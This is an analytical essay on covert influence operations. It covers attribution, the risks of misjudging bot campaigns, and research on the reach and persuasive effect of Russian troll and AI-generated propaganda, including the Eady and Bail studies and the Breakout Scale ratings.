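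OpenAI could identify the campaign because it saw the operators writing their instructions in Chinese, asking for comments in the voices of different Americans and polishing reports about their work. It could then match the generated text and pictures to posts on X. Nobody who saw only the posts would have had this evidence of common control.

OpenAI has a stake in this case because it depends on data centres, and outsiders cannot examine the chatbot logs. But the company also published findings that weaken any suggestion that China was behind the opposition to data centres. The campaign appears to have gained little genuine engagement, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had spread meaningfully beyond the operators' own activity. The company also called the debate legitimate and said the operators had exploited existing concerns.

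Whether data centres raise electricity bills therefore has to be judged on evidence about prices and demand, regardless of the campaign. A resident who makes that complaint at a town meeting is no less sincere if a paid troll in China has posted the same sentence.

### The cost of each mistake

Wrongly calling critics bots makes it easier to ignore real people. A politician who believes that most hostile replies are foreign has an excuse to ignore voters, and a company can use the same excuse to ignore its customers. In the port example, the firm that wants the lease could point to the four hundred bots and dismiss every resident on either side of the argument. The accusation is also hard to answer, because a real person can't easily prove to strangers that nobody is paying them.

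The opposite mistake can put people in danger. *Subtle Censorship via Adversarial Fakeness in Kyrgyzstan* (2019) describes the case of Nedim Turfent, a reporter for a pro-Kurdish news agency in Turkey. In 2016 Turfent published video of soldiers standing over villagers who lay face down with their hands bound. Twitter accounts then taunted people in the area by asking, "Where is Nedim Turfent?" Within days Turfent was in military custody. The taunts stopped after one of the accounts posted a photograph of the reporter there.

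Investigators later linked the accounts that harassed the journalist Turfent to Turkish counter-terrorism units. At first, a moderator might have seen only nationalists abusing him. The accounts' photograph of him in military custody was much stronger evidence, because an ordinary abusive user would have been unlikely to have such a picture, but by the time it appeared, it was too late to warn him.

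Several of the operations that used ChatGPT also harassed individuals. Besides posting about electricity, the Data Center Bandwagon team tried to generate insults against Teacher Li, a Chinese dissident. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement had already targeted him. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on Li. The team also targeted other Chinese political commentators.

Platforms can reduce both risks by protecting targets without first deciding who is behind the attack. A threat of violence breaks the rules whether it comes from a paid troll, a bot or an angry neighbour, so a moderator can remove it at once and help the target limit replies. Investigators can then take the time they need to check whether the same people control the accounts before anyone publicly accuses the accounts of belonging to an operation.

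## Reach and effect: surveys, experiments and engagement counts

To measure an operation's reach and effect, researchers have to trace its messages from the accounts that posted them to readers, and then establish whether those readers think or act differently. Even a perfect list of the operation's accounts would not show whether anyone paid attention to them.

### From posts to actions

The table follows the port campaign through five levels, using invented numbers.

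| Level | In the port example | Usual evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts made | The employee and the bots publish 5,000 posts and comments | Archives and takedown reports | Whether the posts appeared in anyone's feed |
| Accounts reached | The posts appear in the feeds of 60,000 accounts | View counts, follower counts and collected feeds | How many of the accounts belong to bots, or to people who scrolled past |
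| Real people reached | 9,000 residents notice a post, and 1,500 of them read the *Courier* article | Platform data and surveys | Whether they believed it, or already thought the same |
| Beliefs changed | 300 residents start to believe in the bribe | Repeated surveys and experiments | Whether the belief matters to them on polling day |
| Actions changed | 40 residents vote differently or stay at home | Surveys after the vote | How much of the change had other causes |

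The numbers usually shrink from one level to the next, but the top row alone does not show how fast. OpenAI counted about 255,000 views for 50 YouTube videos in an operation it calls Stop News. It found no sign that anyone had reshared the videos or that any news outlet had cited them, and the operation's main X account had 172 followers.

In another case, an X account called Focus Lens News had 17,000 followers. Someone had created it in November 2014 under a different name, tweeted for three days and then left it silent until mid-2024. OpenAI noted that this history is typical of a hijacked account and advised caution about the follower count, since people may have followed it ten years earlier for different content.

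An operation can also change people's behaviour without changing their opinions. For example, threats can make a dissident stop posting, and a forged official email can lead a school to hold a political event.

### American Twitter users in 2016

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, studied the relationship between seeing the IRA's posts and voting. They used a survey of 1,496 Americans who agreed to share their Twitter account names. The polling company YouGov questioned them in three waves between April and October 2016, and asked after the election how they had voted.

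The researchers also collected every post from the accounts each person followed during the eight months before the election, 1.2 billion in all. They used Twitter's published lists to identify 786,634 posts from foreign operations, 86% of them Russian.

Of the people studied, 63% had at least one Russian post in their feed. The researchers applied that share to roughly 51 million American Twitter users and estimated that 32 million might have seen one. This estimate resembles the totals the platforms released, such as Facebook's figure of 126 million users who could have seen Russian content over two years. Someone who had a single post in their feed in eight months counts the same toward the estimate as someone who had thousands.

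One per cent of respondents, about 15 people, received 70% of the Russian posts, and 10% received 98%. Based on the published totals, those 15 people averaged nearly 140 Russian posts a day in their feeds, while the bottom 90% of the sample averaged about ten over the whole eight months. Posts from politicians and news organisations were much less concentrated. The top 1% received 37% of posts from politicians and 24% of those from news organisations.

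Other political material far outnumbered the Russian posts. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 35 from politicians and 106 from national news media. The median number of Russian posts was zero.

People who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents. The pattern held after the researchers controlled for age, other characteristics and social media use. If the aim was to win votes for Donald Trump, most of the posts went to people who were already likely to support him. Few people followed the agency's accounts, and most of the posts reached feeds because ordinary users had retweeted them.

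#### Attitudes and votes

The researchers then checked whether people with more Russian posts in their feeds had changed their answers more between April and October. Respondents had placed themselves, Trump and Hillary Clinton on scales from 0 to 100 for eight issues, such as a wall on the Mexican border. A growing gap between the candidates would have meant people saw politics as more polarised. Comparing each person's answers with their own earlier ones is sensible, because strong Republicans differed from other respondents long before the campaign.

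The researchers found no meaningful relationship with people's positions on the issues, with perceived polarisation or with votes. Only two of the 36 results on issues and polarisation were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce, and neither pointed to greater polarisation.

A result like this is compatible with a small effect. For 17 of the 18 measures of attitude, the researchers could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations. If answers on an issue had a standard deviation of 30 points, that limit would be six points on the 100-point scale.

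For votes, Eady and colleagues' best estimate was that the Russian posts were associated with a fall of 0.18 percentage points in support for Trump, with a 90% interval from a fall of 1.15 points to a rise of 0.78. They compare this with Trump's narrowest victory, a margin of 0.77 points in Wisconsin. They write that the predicted change was below 0.7 points in 95% of their simulations, but the top of their interval is 0.78, just above the Wisconsin margin.

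A voter who switches from Clinton to Trump changes the margin by two votes, so a rise of 0.78 points, the top of the interval, would change it by 1.56 points. But the estimate applies only to Twitter users, about 21% of American adults. If Wisconsin resembled the country, even the top of the interval would have moved the state's margin by only about 0.33 points, less than half of what Clinton needed there. She would also have had to win other states.

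#### What the study could not see

The data show which posts could have appeared in a person's feed, not which ones the person read. Someone who followed 2,000 accounts and opened Twitter twice a week would have missed nearly all of those posts. Errors of this kind tend to make a real relationship look weaker, so the null result is less conclusive than the size of the dataset suggests.

The posts were also not assigned at random. The heaviest recipients were mostly committed Republicans, and the estimates depend largely on them. The study therefore provides little evidence about how 140 Russian posts a day would have affected undecided voters.

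The study by Eady and colleagues covers only Twitter and does not examine the effects of images and videos. Its data, drawn from Twitter feeds full of Republican material, would barely reflect the agency's many Facebook Pages for Black Americans. The study also leaves out hacked material, such as the emails of Clinton's campaign chairman, which reached the public through newspapers and television. The emails' effect could have been much larger or smaller than that of the tweets.

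### The 2017 study

Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019) had reached a similar conclusion in an earlier study, *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes*. They also combined repeated surveys with Twitter data, but for late 2017, and they looked at people who had interacted with the agency's accounts rather than everyone who might have seen a post. According to *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds*, they found no evidence that these interactions had substantially affected six political attitudes and behaviours.

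A person who replied to a post had almost certainly noticed it, whereas a post in a feed may have gone unread. But most readers never reply to or share what they read, so by measuring interactions, the study missed anyone who read the agency's posts without responding to them.

Bail and colleagues found that the people most likely to interact with the agency's accounts were very interested in politics, used Twitter more than once a day and had networks of like-minded users. They suggested that the agency may have failed to sow discord because it mainly reached people who were already highly polarised. This fits the later finding about strong Republicans.

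Eady and colleagues point out, however, that the 2017 study covered only one month, a year after the election, when Twitter had already removed many of the agency's accounts. Bail made similar points in PsyPost's *Study finds no evidence Russian troll campaign impacted polarization* (2019), adding that the team had not examined public trust or the news cycle.

One working paper, by contrast, found that people changed how often they tweeted, and the tone of their tweets, after the agency's automated accounts had contacted them. The paper describes these findings as correlational. The same piece of news could easily have both made people tweet more and attracted the bots.

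The two surveys are good evidence that the IRA's tweets did not greatly change the opinions of the Americans who received them. They are weaker evidence about influence operations in general, because both concern the same company, platform and country.

### Experiments with AI-written propaganda

Experiments can show cause and effect more clearly because researchers randomly assign what each participant reads. Several have tested whether propaganda written by a language model can persuade people.

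In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) gave Americans articles written either by foreign propagandists or by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and asked how far they agreed with the main claim. GPT-3's articles were highly persuasive. When a fluent English speaker improved the instructions or threw out the weaker articles, they could be as persuasive as the propagandists' articles. GPT-3 is several generations old, so the result is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows that persuasive text was already cheap to produce before most of the operations described here adopted AI.

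Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied DC Weekly, a site that posed as an American news outlet with invented journalists and belonged to an operation with links to Russia. Until September 2023 it copied articles with few changes, mostly from the right-wing site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian broadcaster RT. From 20 September it used a language model to rewrite articles, largely from Fox News and Russian state media. The operators revealed this by publishing some of the model's notes to them, including a note that the article favoured Republicans and Trump as requested.

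The site's daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. Production had been unusually low for two months before the change, so the researchers compared the new output with the busier period before that. The range of subjects also widened. The researchers measured this with entropy, which is higher when a text is spread over more topics, and reported a rise from 0.29 to 0.45. That is an increase of about 55%, though they describe the new figure as almost twice the old one.

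To test persuasion, researchers chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each of the two periods and analyzed responses from 880 American adults. Participants read an article, then rated their agreement with its main claim and the credibility of the website. Articles from both periods raised agreement substantially above that of people who had not read them. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods.

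The operators therefore more than doubled their output without an obvious loss of quality. But the experiment does not isolate the effect of AI, because the operators changed their sources at the same time. The researchers also acknowledge that other things inside the operation may have changed.

Producing more text does not bring in readers either. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, told Michigan Public in 2024 that AI helped operators produce more text and better translations but did not solve their main problem, distribution. Later models write far better than GPT-3, but even a well-written article cannot persuade people who don't open it.

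### Reading for a survey and scrolling through a feed

Researchers in these experiments gave participants an article to read, but people on social platforms mostly read other things when they choose for themselves.

Suppose an experiment finds that 20 in every 100 people who read the *Courier* article come to believe the bribery claim. Since 1,500 people read the article, that rate gives an estimate of 300 new believers. Applying it to the 60,000 accounts that had a post about the article in their feeds would give 12,000, but most of those users never read the article. Even the estimate of 300 is reliable only if the readers resemble the people in the experiment, and many of them may have opened the article because they already disliked the politician.

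Survey participants also usually give their opinion immediately after reading, but a resident who reads the *Courier* in March and votes in May will by then have heard the politician's denial, read other news and perhaps forgotten the story.

Forced reading can also understate a campaign's effect, because participants typically see an article once and without social pressure. In the port example, residents see the same accusation several times, from apparently different neighbours. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* describes the well-established "illusory truth effect", in which repetition makes a statement seem truer. A language model can repeat a claim in hundreds of wordings, so readers may not notice that they all come from one source.

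The results of the experiments and the feed studies are therefore compatible. Propaganda can persuade people who read it carefully and still change very little if few persuadable people read it that way. Researchers could measure its effect better by randomly varying what appears in people's real feeds and questioning them weeks later, but exposing voters to a covert campaign during an election would be hard to defend ethically.

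### The Breakout Scale

Investigators usually have to judge an operation long before anyone can run a survey. Many use the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo published in 2020. It relies on information that outsiders can observe and verify as soon as the material appears (Brookings, *The Breakout Scale*), and it does not require measuring changes in people's behaviour (Brookings, *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale*, 2020).

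*The Breakout Scale* classifies influence operations by how far their material has spread. It distinguishes operations that stay in one community on one platform from those that reach other communities, other platforms or traditional media. The table gives the six categories with examples from OpenAI's reports.

| Category | How far the material has spread | Operation that OpenAI placed there |
|---|---|---|
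| 1 | One community on one platform | "Tech and Tariffs", which spread false claims about ChatGPT on X |
| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform | The social media comments in "Bogus Bylines" |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | Stop News, in an assessment from October 2024 |
| 4 | Mainstream media | The articles in "Bogus Bylines" |
| 5 | Politicians, celebrities or other prominent people | "Dark Clark" |
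| 6 | A policy response, violence or another concrete action | None |

High ratings are rare. When OpenAI announced its first five cases in May 2024, none scored above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). The two Chinese campaigns about American technology policy that OpenAI described in June 2026 scored 1 and 2, CyberScoop reported. Most of the posts OpenAI identified from the lower-rated campaign, Tech and Tariffs, had little or no visible engagement.

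The categories rank operations but don't measure how far apart they are, so an operation in Category 4 has not necessarily had twice the effect of one in Category 2. It may not have had more readers either, since a short article in a small newspaper counts as media pickup while a post with a million views inside one community does not. In an earlier case, Chinese operators planted long articles in Latin American media, possibly by paying for them. OpenAI put the operation in Category 4 but said it could not establish how many people had engaged with the articles.

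*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale works well for operations that depend on going viral but has limits for others. Harassment of individual dissidents, for example, can succeed without leaving Category 1.

*Impact frameworks and indicators* (2025) lists several other frameworks, including the Impact-Risk Index, which EU DisinfoLab developed to rate single hoaxes. A score for one hoax can be more precise, but it does not cover an operation that pushes dozens of stories and succeeds with one.

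### The October 2026 ratings

Dark Clark was the first operation OpenAI placed in Category 5, largely because a Polish politician responded to the story about the Bandera event at a Peruvian school.

That rating depends partly on whether the operators caused the event, which remains unconfirmed. If the school had planned the event anyway, the politician was reacting to real news, and the operators at most helped publicise it.

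The other question is whether Category 5 is too low. If a forged email did persuade schools to hold political events, people took concrete action because of the operation, which sounds like Category 6. OpenAI's rating is a reasonable compromise, but it could move up or down because of a single disputed email.

The politician's response is also weak evidence of persuasion. Many Poles already detested Bandera, and a far-right politician needed little encouragement to say so. The story gave the politician an occasion to speak, but nobody has shown that it changed the politician's opinion or any Polish voter's.

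#### Planted stories and fake accounts

According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI exposed 30 covert operations in two and a half years and concluded that the ones that got material into real media outlets tended to reach further than the ones that relied on fake social media accounts.

The conclusion is plausible, since an established outlet already has readers and a new fake account has none. But if reach is measured on the Breakout Scale, the finding is partly true by definition. Any operation that places an article in the mainstream media goes into Category 4 or above, even if nobody reads the article.

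The Iranian operation, Bogus Bylines, allows a fairer comparison because the same operators both posted comments and got articles published. Their batches of comments drew few likes, views or replies. One of the outlets that published their articles had nearly 2 million followers on Facebook, according to Antoniuk. The articles probably reached more people than the comments did, although a follower count doesn't show how many people read them.

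Some outlets were easier to get into than others. One of the invented journalists posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site, where anyone can sign up and staff do not review posts beforehand. NPR found the posts still online after OpenAI's report, while the Middle East Monitor had taken down the invented authors' pages.

### When journalists and politicians pass it on

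News organisations have also quoted fake personas that had not offered them articles. Josephine Lukito and Chris Wells (2018) searched 33 major American news outlets for tweets by known IRA accounts and found that 32 had included at least one. Journalists had mostly used the tweets as examples of what ordinary people thought. The agency ran accounts posing as angry conservatives and as Black activists, and a reporter who wanted either for a story could quickly find one on Twitter.

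This complicates the comparison between Russian posts and news in the 2016 survey. The average respondent had 106 posts a day from news organisations, and some may have linked to articles that quoted the agency. Eady and colleagues would have counted those posts as news. There were probably few of them, but a tweet quoted in a newspaper also gains credibility, because readers assume a journalist has checked who wrote it.

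Most articles on the website DC Weekly were background material that made it look like a working newspaper. The operators placed more than a dozen invented stories among them, largely about Ukrainian corruption. One claimed that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had bought luxury yachts. Wack and colleagues report that tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated this claim on social media.

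The yacht story would reach Category 5 on the Breakout Scale, and it spread while Congress was debating aid to Ukraine. It could conceivably have affected policy, but members who already opposed the aid had good reason to repeat it. To show that it did affect policy, a researcher would need evidence that someone changed their position after hearing it.

Dark Clark's operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the claims drew fact-checks and official denials. Officials rarely deny something that nobody has heard, so a denial is decent evidence that a claim had spread. Fact-checks and denials can also bring the claim to people who had missed it, although those people see it with the correction attached.

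### Distrust as an effect

An influence operation may also have an effect simply because people believe it worked. Eady and colleagues suggest that the Russian campaign may have had its largest effects "by convincing Americans that its campaign was successful". Many Americans came to think that Russia had decided the 2016 election. That belief led some to question whether Trump was a legitimate president, and the researchers suggest it may have made Americans more willing to accept claims of voter fraud in 2020.

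This hypothesis is reasonable, but their study did not test it. They measured opinions on issues, perceptions of the candidates and votes, not trust in elections, and Bail and colleagues did not measure trust either. The last part of the argument is the weakest, because the people who thought Russia had elected Trump were mostly his opponents, while those who believed the fraud claims in 2020 were mostly his supporters. The first belief could have led to the second only indirectly, for example by making accusations of a stolen election more normal. American politicians were also making such accusations without Russian help.

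A survey experiment could test part of the hypothesis. One group would read an accurate report of an operation, including its small audience, a second would read a report that gave only the number of fake accounts, and a third would read nothing. If trust in elections fell most in the second group, reporting that leaves out audience size would be adding to the distrust that the operators want to create.

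Voters have a right to know that someone is deceiving them, and a government that hid its knowledge of an influence operation would lose far more trust if the secret came out. Investigators can reduce the harm of disclosure by publishing the number of real people reached alongside the number of accounts, and by saying when they don't know how many people were reached.

In the port example, suppose the "no" campaign loses by 3,000 votes and a newspaper then reveals the four hundred bots. Thousands of the campaign's supporters may conclude that a foreign company stole the vote and reject the result, although the bots led only 40 residents to vote differently or stay at home, too few to change the outcome.
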